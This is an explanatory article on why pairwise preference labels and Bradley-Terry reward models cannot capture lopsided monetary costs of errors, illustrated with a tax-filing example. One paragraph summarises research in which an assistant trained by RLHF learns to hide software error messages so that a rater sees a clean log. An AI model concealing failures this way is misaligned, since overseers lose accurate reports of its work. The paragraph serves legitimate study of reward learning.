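# Why pairwise preference data cannot encode asymmetric monetary costs of errors

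## What does a preference comparison record, and what is an asymmetric cost?

A pairwise comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred, with no amount attached. Companies that build language models collect large numbers of these comparisons and use them to adjust how a model answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT when it announced the model in late 2022.

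An adviser's errors have asymmetric costs when a mistake in one direction costs more than a mistake in the other. Such costs arise wherever people give advice under uncertainty. A doctor who orders a needless scan wastes some money and an afternoon, but one who sends home a patient with an early tumour may do many times more harm. Errors in tax, insurance and investment advice are often just as lopsided, and people now ask language models for all these kinds of advice. Preference comparisons can teach a model to account for these differences only if the comparisons record them. Otherwise, developers have to supply the information another way.

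### From two answers to a tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the procedure into three steps. Engineers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They gather comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In 2026 this is one part of a longer sequence called post-training, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. According to Lambert, the preference stage mostly shapes style and subtler tastes that are hard to write down as rules. Training on checkable problems doesn't by itself account for the price of errors either, because a checker that returns one for a correct answer and zero for an incorrect one gives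 every error the same score.

A preference comparison records two options and a label showing which one the rater preferred. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early experiment with agents that played Atari games, a person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and marked the better one. The experimenters stored the clips and a label, which gave half its weight to each clip if the person judged them equally good. They left out pairs that the person could not compare. With language models, the rater compares responses instead of clips. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) represents each entry as a prompt, two responses, and a label that is 1 if the rater preferred the first response and −1 otherwise. The format is the same when the rater is another language model.

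As Lambert points out, a preference label means only that the chosen answer was better than the alternative shown, not that it was correct. Both answers may be right, or both wrong, and the pair can still be used for training.

To turn choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which people first used for jobs like ranking sports teams. Each answer has a hidden strength, a positive number, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

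P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that raters pick A about 73% of the time, and gaps of 2.2 and 4.6 correspond to 90% and 99%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Adding ten points to both scores changes none of these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the score of another answer.

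Training then fits the scores to the recorded choices. For each comparison the engineers compute the log loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjust the network to bring down the average. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer ahead by 2.2, the loss is about 0.1. If it has the pair the wrong way round by the same distance, the loss is about 2.3, and the correction is correspondingly stronger. Nothing else about the comparison affects the size of this correction to the gap. A choice that turned on a misplaced comma and a choice that turned on a missed tax penalty pull equally hard on the reward gap when the current gaps are equal.

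The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. In its training data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. The reward model can score answers, including those no rater has seen, only by generalising from features that many texts share.

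In the last step the engineers adjust the language model to maximise

average score − β × KL(tuned model, starting model).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving only a handful of high-scoring replies.

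In the exact solution to this objective, the tuned model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The odds of answer A against answer B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). With β = 1, a reward gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 9; with β = 0.5, it multiplies them by about 81. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put answers in the right order, which is true when a system writes several answers and keeps the top scorer. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gap also matters, because it determines how far the tuned model shifts toward the higher-reward answer. But that gap is measured in the log-odds of a rater's choice, and no step of the calculation uses an amount of money.

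Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the exact solution around and solve it for the score:

r(answer) = β log [tuned probability / starting probability] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both answers in a comparison share the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the reward gap. The remaining terms go into the log loss, and engineers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward network or a reinforcement-learning loop. This simplifies training, but DPO still uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it has no access to information that the labels lack.

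Some developers collect more than a bare choice. Lambert describes rating scales with five or eight steps, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and reports that developers commonly reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For Llama 2, Meta instead used preference strength in training by subtracting a margin from the reward gap inside the loss, so that a strongly preferred answer needed a larger gap. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises such margins as ad hoc and fits a statistical model designed for ordered categories. On comparisons held back from training, the model's predictions of preference strength were within one level of the rater's grade about 85% of the time. This approach recovers information that the usual pipeline discards, but a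 grade such as "much better" is still not an amount of money.

### The cost table and the decision threshold

When errors have different costs, the standard approach is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a classic source, starts from a table of what each action costs in each possible state of the world. An action's expected cost is the sum of its costs across those states, each weighted by the state's probability.

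Take an adviser whose client asks whether to file a certain tax form. The figures are made up, but easy to work with. Preparing the form costs 300 dollars. Failing to file it when the law requires it brings a penalty of 10,000 dollars; the client has at least saved the 300 for preparation, so this mistake costs 9,700 dollars more than correct advice would have. The cost table for the filing example is then:

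| | Filing is required | Filing is not required |
|---|---|---|
| Advise "file" | 0 dollars | 300 dollars |
| Advise "do not file" | 9,700 dollars | 0 dollars |

Treat "file" as the positive answer. Advising it needlessly is a false positive, with cost c_FP, and failing to advise it when the law requires filing is a false negative, with cost c_FN. Let p be the probability that the law requires filing. The advice "file" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. The advice "do not file" is wrong with probability p, and its expected cost is p × c_FN. "File" is cheaper when

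(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which an action has the lower expected cost. In the filing example it is 300 / (300 + 9,700), or 3%, so the adviser should recommend filing whenever the chance that the law requires it is above 3%.

If the chance is instead 10%, "do not file" is the correct advice nine times in ten, but its expected cost is 0.10 × 9,700 = 970 dollars, compared with 0.90 × 300 = 270 dollars for "file". Over a hundred such clients, an adviser who always says "do not file" is right about ninety times and costs them about 97,000 dollars in total, while one who always says "file" is wrong about ninety times and costs them about 27,000 dollars.

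| Chance that filing is required | Expected cost of "file" | Expected cost of "do not file" | Advice more often right | Cheaper advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 297 dollars | 97 dollars | do not file | do not file |
| 3% | 291 dollars | 291 dollars | do not file | equal |
| 10% | 270 dollars | 970 dollars | do not file | file |
| 40% | 180 dollars | 3,880 dollars | do not file | file |
| 60% | 120 dollars | 5,820 dollars | file | file |

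At probabilities between 3% and 50%, the advice that is more often right is also more expensive. An adviser who cares only about being right will use a threshold of 50%, which is what the formula gives when the two errors cost the same. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms implicitly use this threshold because they are designed to maximise accuracy. When the costs are unequal, it can be rational to act as if the less likely state were true. In Elkan's example, a bank may refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

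The entries in a cost table depend on the baseline used to measure them. Elkan criticises the table that accompanies a well-known German credit dataset, in which refusing a bad borrower costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, because it makes no loan, but whoever drew up the table counted a forgone profit as a payment. The filing table is similar, since each entry is the extra cost over the best advice in that state. Its entries therefore don't record what clients actually pay, but this doesn't affect the choice between the two actions. Counted in cash, "file" costs every client 300 dollars, and at a 10% chance "do not file" costs 1,000 on average. The difference is 700 dollars, the same as between the table's average costs of 970 and 270.

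For a choice between two actions, only the ratio of the two error costs matters. Multiplying both costs by ten, or dividing both by a hundred, leaves the threshold at 3%. The absolute amounts matter when there is a third option with its own price. Suppose the adviser can pass the question to a specialist who charges 100 dollars and is always right. At a 10% chance, paying the specialist has a lower expected cost than giving either piece of advice. If the two errors instead cost 3 dollars and 97 dollars, the ratio and threshold would be the same, but the specialist's fee would be more than the cost of either error.

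The rule also needs a reliable probability. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) states the same threshold for a decision-maker who receives a probability from a trained system and then applies the costs. This works if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a system reports 10% for clients of whom only 2% have to file, the adviser will recommend filing when not filing would be cheaper, even if the adviser knows the costs exactly.

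### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information ranks things, as the finishing order of a race does, while cardinal information also measures the gaps between them, as the runners' times do. A pairwise comparison is ordinal, but the decision threshold is a ratio of two amounts and so needs cardinal information. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two improvements that nearly every rater would endorse: fixing an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Each is recorded as a single win. A finer rating scale is of limited help, because a mark of five out of five does not mean five times as good as a mark of one. Dollar amounts can be compared as ratios, so Whitfill and Slocum ask raters how much they say they would pay to have one answer instead of another. In the filing example, a rater who has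 worked through the sums at a 10% chance will mark "file" as the better advice, but the label will not include the 700-dollar difference between "file" and "do not file".

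## Why can different costs leave the same preference data?

Suppose a hundred clients ask the question in the filing example, and their prompts read alike. The law requires ten of the clients to file. For each client, a rater who knows how the case turned out compares "file" with "do not file" and prefers the answer that proved correct. "Do not file" wins ninety comparisons and "file" wins ten.

Because the prompts read alike, the reward model has to give all hundred the same reward gap. Call it g, counted in favour of "do not file". The average log loss is

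L(g) = −0.9 log σ(g) − 0.1 log σ(−g).

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − 0.9, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.9, which gives g = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. More generally, if the law requires filing with probability p, the same steps give g = ln((1 − p) / p).

Neither formula contains a cost. Now swap the two amounts, so that filing needlessly costs 9,700 dollars and failing to file costs 300:

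| At a 10% chance that filing is required | Original costs | Swapped costs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of "file" | 270 dollars | 8,730 dollars |
| Expected cost of "do not file" | 970 dollars | 30 dollars |
| Cheaper advice | file | do not file |
| Comparisons won by "do not file" | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Fitted gap in favour of "do not file" | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A training method that uses only the labels must produce the same model in both columns, and in one of them the model's advice will be wrong. Collecting more labels doesn't help, since a million comparisons would only estimate the same gap, ln 9, more precisely. DPO minimises the same loss and arrives at the same gap. Under the original costs, a system that picks the higher-scoring answer costs each client an average of 700 dollars more than the best advice. Making the system always advise "file" would remove that excess, but under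 the swapped costs it would cost each client an average of 8,700 dollars more than the best advice.

The logistic function can still convert the gap back into the 10% chance. But the gap changes sign at a probability of 50%, so picking the higher score applies the threshold that Elkan attributes to systems built for accuracy.

Writing the amounts into the prompt would not change this as long as raters reward correctness. The two columns would have different prompts but the same ninety-to-ten split, so a reward model trained on them would learn that the amounts don't affect the score.

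The derivation depends on raters preferring the correct answer. Raters who did not know the outcome and instead minimized expected cost would choose "file" under the original costs and "do not file" under the swapped ones, so the labels would differ. But even these labels would contain very little information about the costs. If there were a 10% chance that filing was needed and needless filing cost 300 dollars, these raters would choose "file" whenever a missed filing cost more than 2,700 dollars. Their labels would be identical for a loss of 3,000 dollars and a loss of 3 million. How much the data reflect the costs therefore depends on what raters know and what they are supposed to judge.

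### What raters see when they choose

Published guidelines mostly concern the text of the responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that judge other models' answers, has raters compare two responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For safety, raters favor the less harmful response, with a preference for respectful and inoffensive ones. None of the criteria covers what a wrong answer would cost the person who relied on it.

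For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, NVIDIA's researchers told raters to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave it unrated. Raters who followed this rule produced no comparisons in these fields, where errors tend to have the most lopsided costs. A reward model trained on the dataset can score an answer about insurance only by generalising from other subjects.

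Wang and colleagues ask raters to weigh the impact of mistakes instead of counting them. In their example, a question about who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names the wrong winner should lose to one that names the right winner but gets the date and the city wrong. This judges severity by how badly the answer fails the question and leaves out the consequences for the reader. About 49% of the raters' short written justifications contained a word associated with correctness, about the same share contained a word associated with clarity or format, and 31% contained a word about length. Keyword counts miss a good deal, so these shares are probably too low, but they suggest that presentation mattered to raters about as much as accuracy.

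OpenAI's early work came closer to accounting for the stakes of errors, but mainly in evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, and reversed that order for the final evaluation. The evaluation instructions let a much more helpful answer beat a slightly more truthful one, except in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. They also told raters to rank lower the answer more likely to harm the end user. The instructions amount to a rudimentary cost rule with two levels, high stakes and everything else.

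Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge the stakes. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report from December 2024 that Google had told a contractor's raters to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises a Guardian investigation in which a rater described pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that such ratings help it measure its products and do not directly affect its models. The two reports are therefore better evidence about working conditions than about training data.

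Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of the gap between what happens and what a rater sees. In their model the rater observes only part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by the expected value under that belief:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × [believed value of A − believed value of B]),

where b measures how consistently the rater picks the option that seems better. They show that, even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater. In their example, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages; if the rater takes a clean log as a sign of success, training rewards the hiding. The filing example has a similar blind spot, although nobody needs to conceal anything. The penalty arrives months after the rater has read the two answers, and the client pays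 it. A conscientious rater who wrongly believes that the penalty is 500 dollars will do the sums at a 10% chance and choose "do not file".

One response is to let raters see the outcome before they choose. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on comparisons made right after the conversation and another on comparisons made after a simulated outcome, such as the buyer finding that the television lacked the resolution they needed. A large language model made the comparisons in place of human raters. Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other, rated it on a five-point scale, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and rated it again.

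| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people could hardly tell the two versions apart. For the version trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's initial ratings and what the buyer got. Immediate judgements can therefore be badly wrong even about whether advice was good, let alone about how much bad advice costs.

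Collecting feedback after the outcome solves the first of these problems but not the second. The utility in the table is 0 if the person buys nothing, −1 if the product fails the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A useless television therefore scores −1 whether it cost 200 dollars or 2,000. In the cost-swap derivation, every rater also knew which answer had proved correct, yet the hundred comparisons still produced a gap of ln 9 under both sets of costs. Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes partly because exposing real people to real losses raises practical and ethical difficulties. A rater who had personally paid the 9,700 dollars would surely know the difference, but could still report only a preference.

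### What the label and the training loss keep

A binary label holds at most one bit of information, and that bit records which output was preferred. This is true even when experts do the labeling. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work products from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and took more than an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. The experts' written reasons show this difference, but the win rate does not, because a loss over slide layout lowers it as much as a loss over a miscalculated total. The study measured models rather than training them, but a reward model would receive the same kind of label.

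Developers who collect grades often drop them before training. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, did this with a "slightly better" option. Wang and colleagues kept three grades in each direction. Their top grade, "much better", applies when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, but also when the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting. A model trained on these grades would still treat a serious error and an ugly layout as equal.

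*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) estimates preference strength from information outside the label, such as how long a rater took to decide. The method ranks each rater's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to quicker choices. On synthetic data with simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A quick choice is often an easy one, but speed doesn't reliably show what a mistake costs, because a rater can spot a spelling error in a second and may need ten minutes to notice that an answer overlooks a filing requirement.

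The training loss counts each pair once, unless developers weight it by a grade of how strong the preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that it is unclear whether a strong preference should then count two or three times as much as a weak one. The costs of the two mistakes in the filing example differ by a factor of 32, a ratio that no grading scale includes.

### An impossibility result with two prompts

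The cost-swap derivation used a single question with an uncertain answer. Whitfill and Slocum prove a more general result that doesn't require uncertainty. They consider a developer with preferences over whole models, a set of feasible models that training could produce, and a dataset in which each entry states which of two answers is better. They show that no algorithm can use such a dataset to pick the developer's favourite feasible model for all possible preferences and feasible sets.

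The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives the right advice about a tax form but misspells a word on a product label, while model B spells the label correctly but gets the form wrong. No other model is feasible. For one developer, the tax error costs $9,700 and the misspelling costs $3, so A is better. For another, the tax error carries a $3 penalty, but the misspelling means reprinting the labels for $9,700, so B is better. Both developers prefer correct tax advice to incorrect advice and correct spelling to incorrect spelling, so their datasets are identical. The algorithm therefore picks the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

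Choosing a model by counting wins can be worse than tossing a coin in such cases. In an illustration by Whitfill and Slocum, one model wins two of three prompts, but each win is worth 0.2 units, while the other model's single win is worth 100. The model with more wins therefore provides less than a hundredth of the other's benefit.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that succeeds in every case, but one could still succeed in most cases, for example if important prompts get more comparisons. The theorem also assumes each label is a fixed fact about which answer is better, so it doesn't settle whether the frequencies of noisy choices could reveal more. Most importantly, it depends on a limited set of feasible models. If training could also produce a model that gets both the form and the label right, both developers would want that model, and the data would be enough to identify it.

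Whitfill and Slocum offer one measurement of whether real training faces such trade-offs. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. In DPO, the tuned model begins as a copy of the starting model, so every reward gap starts at 0 and every loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. A comparison can end above that value only if training has moved the odds toward the answer that the rater rejected.

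So in roughly a quarter of the cases the model got worse by the raters' standard, even though it improved on average. Some of the labels may have been mistaken, since the raters whom Whitfill and Slocum hired agreed with one another only about 67% of the time in a separate check. The model may also have generalised badly to held-out prompts without gaining anything elsewhere in exchange. Tracking the comparisons used in training would separate these explanations better. The run does show that the average loss can fall while the model gets worse in many individual cases, and nothing in the loss steers those setbacks toward prompts where errors cost less.

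### When order is enough

For many tasks, knowing the order of the answers is enough, because one answer is certainly the best and engineers can improve the answer to each prompt without affecting answers to other prompts. A client who asks for the date of a filing deadline should get the right date, whether a wrong one would cost 10 dollars or 10,000. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about tasks with deterministic outcomes, where the best behaviour depends only on how the outcomes rank.

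*GOPO* (2026) makes a case for ignoring the size of rewards in training. Reward models learn from rankings, but the usual reinforcement-learning step treats their scores as meaningful quantities. GOPO uses the ranks of the answers instead. This loses no information about monetary costs, because the size of the scores never contained that information.

Once outcomes are uncertain, however, ranking them correctly is not enough to determine the best action. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a consistently mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Even if everyone agrees on the order (good, mediocre, catastrophic), the choice depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others. In the filing example, a rater may rightly rank correct advice best, needless filing second, and a missed filing worst.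 If a missed filing costs 9,700 dollars and there is a 10% chance that filing is needed, "file" has an expected cost of 270 dollars, against 970 for "do not file". If a missed filing costs 1,000 dollars instead, the ranking is the same, but the expected cost of "do not file" falls to 100 dollars, making it the better advice.

Size also matters because the KL penalty makes prompts compete for improvement. Whitfill and Slocum note that penalising distance from the starting model is equivalent to capping it. All prompts share this cap, so a large change on one leaves less room for change on the others. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes tuning under the penalty as only reweighting answers that the starting model already supports, so the probability of a bad answer never falls to zero.

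Suppose the best answer is certain for two prompts, one about a letter that needs correct spelling and one about a client who definitely has to file a tax return. If raters choose the better answer 99% of the time on both, both have a reward gap of 4.6. If the starting model was evenly split between the good and bad answers and β = 1, the tuned model still gives the bad answer 1% of the time on each prompt. At that rate, a misspelling that costs 3 dollars adds an average of 3 cents per letter, while the wrong tax advice adds an average of 97 dollars per client.

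The result is worse if the starting model usually gave the wrong advice, for example by telling nine out of ten such clients not to file. Tuning multiplies the odds of the right advice by 99, from 1:9 to 11:1. One client in twelve still gets the wrong advice, and the average cost is about 808 dollars per client. Engineers can reduce this average by lowering β, and at β = 0.5 it falls to about 9 dollars. But β applies to every prompt, so lowering it also moves the model further from its starting point on spelling, where the extra movement saves at most 3 cents a letter.

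## Can the frequency of choices reveal the size of a loss?

Raters who minimise expected cost and never slip produce the same labels whether a missed filing costs 3,000 dollars or 3 million. Real raters do slip, and they presumably slip less often when one answer is much better than the other. If so, the share of raters who choose an answer carries information about how much better it is. This is the best argument that ordinary preference data could encode costs after all, and the Bradley-Terry model makes it exact. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, then

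r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

so the frequency of a choice fixes the reward gap.

For example, suppose a client has a 10% chance of having to file, and raters estimate the expected costs with some error. They choose "file" with probability σ(D / 700), where D is the average saving from filing, in dollars. The 700 is the raters' noise scale, so when one answer is $700 better, they choose it 73% of the time.

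| Cost of a missed filing | Average saving from "file" | Raters who choose "file" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | −170 dollars | 44% |
| 3,000 dollars | 30 dollars | 51% |
| 9,700 dollars | 700 dollars | 73% |
| 20,000 dollars | 1,730 dollars | 92% |
| 3 million dollars | 299,730 dollars | practically all |

Anyone who knows the noise scale can work backwards from the frequency of choices to the size of the loss. A share of 73% implies a saving of about 700 dollars, which implies that a missed filing costs about 9,700 dollars. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem does not rule this out.

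Raters are certainly noisy enough. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of them. If every pair had the same reward gap, that figure would mean participants choose the better answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4. There is also some evidence that agreement rises with the strength of a preference. When people compared interface designs in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), weak preferences matched the majority's choice 66.9% of the time and strong ones 77.7%.

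### What unlimited comparisons could recover

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which reward functions remain possible after an unlimited number of comparisons. They use a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. Raters compare two stretches of behaviour and choose one with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, based on the total reward of each stretch and a known level of noise.

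If raters can compare stretches of any length, the choice frequencies determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This includes the zero point, because raters may compare a single step with an empty stretch, whose total is zero. If they compare only complete histories from the starting state, the rewards are not quite determined, because one can move reward between steps without changing the gaps between totals, as long as the total of every complete history changes by the same amount. Comparisons of whole answers from a language model are closer to this second case, since the frequencies fix the gaps but not the overall level.

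Noiseless comparisons reveal less about rewards than noisy ones. They determine the rewards up to a common multiplier in the most favourable environments, but only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero in the least favourable. In the filing table, a perfect rater chooses "file" every time, whether a missed filing costs 9,700 dollars or 20,000. A noisy rater makes fewer mistakes as the loss grows, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the loss.

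Skalse and colleagues also find that, despite the remaining ambiguity, most of the data sources they study, including noisy comparisons and choices between lotteries, provide enough information to identify the best behaviour in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because they reveal only the order of preferences, which is not enough to identify the best behaviour when outcomes are uncertain.

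They warn, however, that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Raters have to judge every pair so many times that the frequency is exact, and their errors have to follow the assumed formula, because many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes at all. Preference datasets for language models meet neither condition.

### One comparison per pair

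Even with the right kind of noise, large gaps are very hard to measure. A gap of 5 means raters choose the lower-scoring answer about once in 150 comparisons, and a gap of 10 means about once in 22,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one such choice, developers would need about 450 comparisons of the same pair in the first case and about 66,000 in the second. With far fewer, raters will probably choose the higher-scoring answer every time in both cases.

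The problem is worse when the loss is measured in money, because the number of comparisons per reversal grows exponentially with the loss. At a noise scale of 700 dollars, each additional 700 dollars of loss multiplies that number by about 2.7. For a client who definitely has to file, "do not file" is 9,700 dollars worse. That is 13.9 times the noise scale, so a reversal occurs about once in a million comparisons.

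Noisier raters would make the large loss measurable but the small one hard to measure. If they chose correctly 90% of the time with 9,700 dollars at stake, they would do so only 51.7% of the time with 300 dollars at stake, and it would take around 3,500 comparisons to distinguish that from a coin toss. A single noise scale therefore works only for a narrow range of losses, and the losses from the two errors in the filing example differ by a factor of 32.

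Actual datasets fall far short of these numbers. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that each pair usually has one comparison, or at most a few. With one comparison, the observed frequency is always 100% for the chosen answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite gap between the two answers' rewards. Milder preferences can also produce unanimous results. If raters prefer an answer 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time.

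Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO training moves towards this infinite gap for every value of β when no answer appears in more than one comparison and the model can adjust each answer's probability freely. The KL penalty can slow the optimiser, but it doesn't change the limit the optimiser approaches. Complete freedom is an extreme assumption, but they argue that it is more realistic than it looks, because language models have billions of parameters and far fewer comparisons to fit.

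Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the finite gaps fitted in practice to regularisation, which penalises extreme scores, and the underfitting that results. Suppose engineers add a penalty of (λ/2) × gap² to the log loss of a single comparison. The gap that minimises the total loss is about 3.4 when λ = 0.01 and about 5.2 when λ = 0.001. The size of the gap then depends on λ, which the engineers probably chose for reasons unrelated to what a mistake costs.

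The other influence is generalisation from similar pairs. The objection therefore partly holds, since many similar prompts can substitute for many comparisons of one pair. The hundred clients in the cost-swap derivation served this purpose, but the resulting frequency was the share of clients who did not have to file, which would have been the same whatever the errors cost.

Pooling also combines comparisons from different subjects. If well-formatted answers nearly always win, and raters split over tax questions because they find them difficult, the reward model will learn a larger reward gap for formatting than for tax.

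Large fitted reward gaps are also sensitive to small changes in the learned probabilities. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine two models trained on the same data, in which option A beats option C 99% of the time. One model learns 98.01% and the other 99.99%, a difference that could come from random variation in training. But the reward gap between A and C is 3.9 in the first model and 9.2 in the second. If both have also learned that C beats B only 2% of the time, the first model gives A an even chance of beating B, while the second gives it a chance of more than 95%.

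### Rater noise is the unit of reward

Suppose developers could afford millions of comparisons for every pair. They would still have to convert gaps into dollars. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the choice probability as

P(A preferred to B) = σ([r(A) − r(B)] / q),

where q is the noise scale for that prompt. Choices determine only the ratio inside the function. Doubling the true difference and doubling the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so a 73% share fits a difference of 700 dollars with a noise scale of 700 as well as it fits 70 dollars with a noise scale of 70. The standard Bradley-Terry model settles the matter by setting q to 1 everywhere. Theoretical work often makes the same kind of assumption: *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) takes the noise level as known, and so do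 the theorems of Skalse and colleagues. A reward gap therefore counts units of rater noise.

This would do little harm if the noise scale, in dollars, were the same for every prompt. All gaps would be off by one common factor, and the decision threshold needs only the ratio of the two error costs. But there is no reason to expect a constant scale, because how consistently people choose depends on how easily they can see the difference. Here are three comparisons with invented noise scales:

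| What is wrong with the worse answer | Extra cost | Noise scale | Reward gap | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling | 3 dollars | 0.50 dollars | 6 | 99.8% |
| A tax error that any rater can spot | 9,700 dollars | 1,617 dollars | 6 | 99.8% |
| A tax error that few raters can spot | 9,700 dollars | 9,700 dollars | 1 | 73% |

The first two rows put dollar amounts on Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice. The third row is arguably more worrying, because questions about tax, insurance and medicine are often both expensive to get wrong and hard for a rater to judge, and that difficulty shrinks the gap. A model tuned on these gaps would avoid the 3-dollar misspelling more strongly than the hidden 9,700-dollar error.

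Some of the noise comes from disagreement between people rather than hesitation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the choice probability as the chance that a randomly selected person prefers one answer, so it measures how widely people agree. People may all agree about a trivial improvement but disagree about a vital one. Agreement also varies with the kind of material. In the interface study, two people chose the same design 62% of the time overall but 72% when the screens contained forms, perhaps because forms are easier to judge.

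Khorasani and colleagues show when the noise scale, q, can be recovered. Suppose three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, are compared in all three possible pairs, and each comparison has a known margin, an amount in reward units that the model subtracts from the reward gap before dividing by q. The gap between A and C equals the sum of the other two gaps, so the three results can be combined to cancel the unknown rewards. If the margins don't cancel as well, what remains gives q. For example, margins of 1, 1 and 1 work, but margins of 1, 1 and 2 cancel. A single comparison is never enough, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair. Even where the method works, q is in the same units as the margins, so it is in dollars only if someone has set the margins in dollars.

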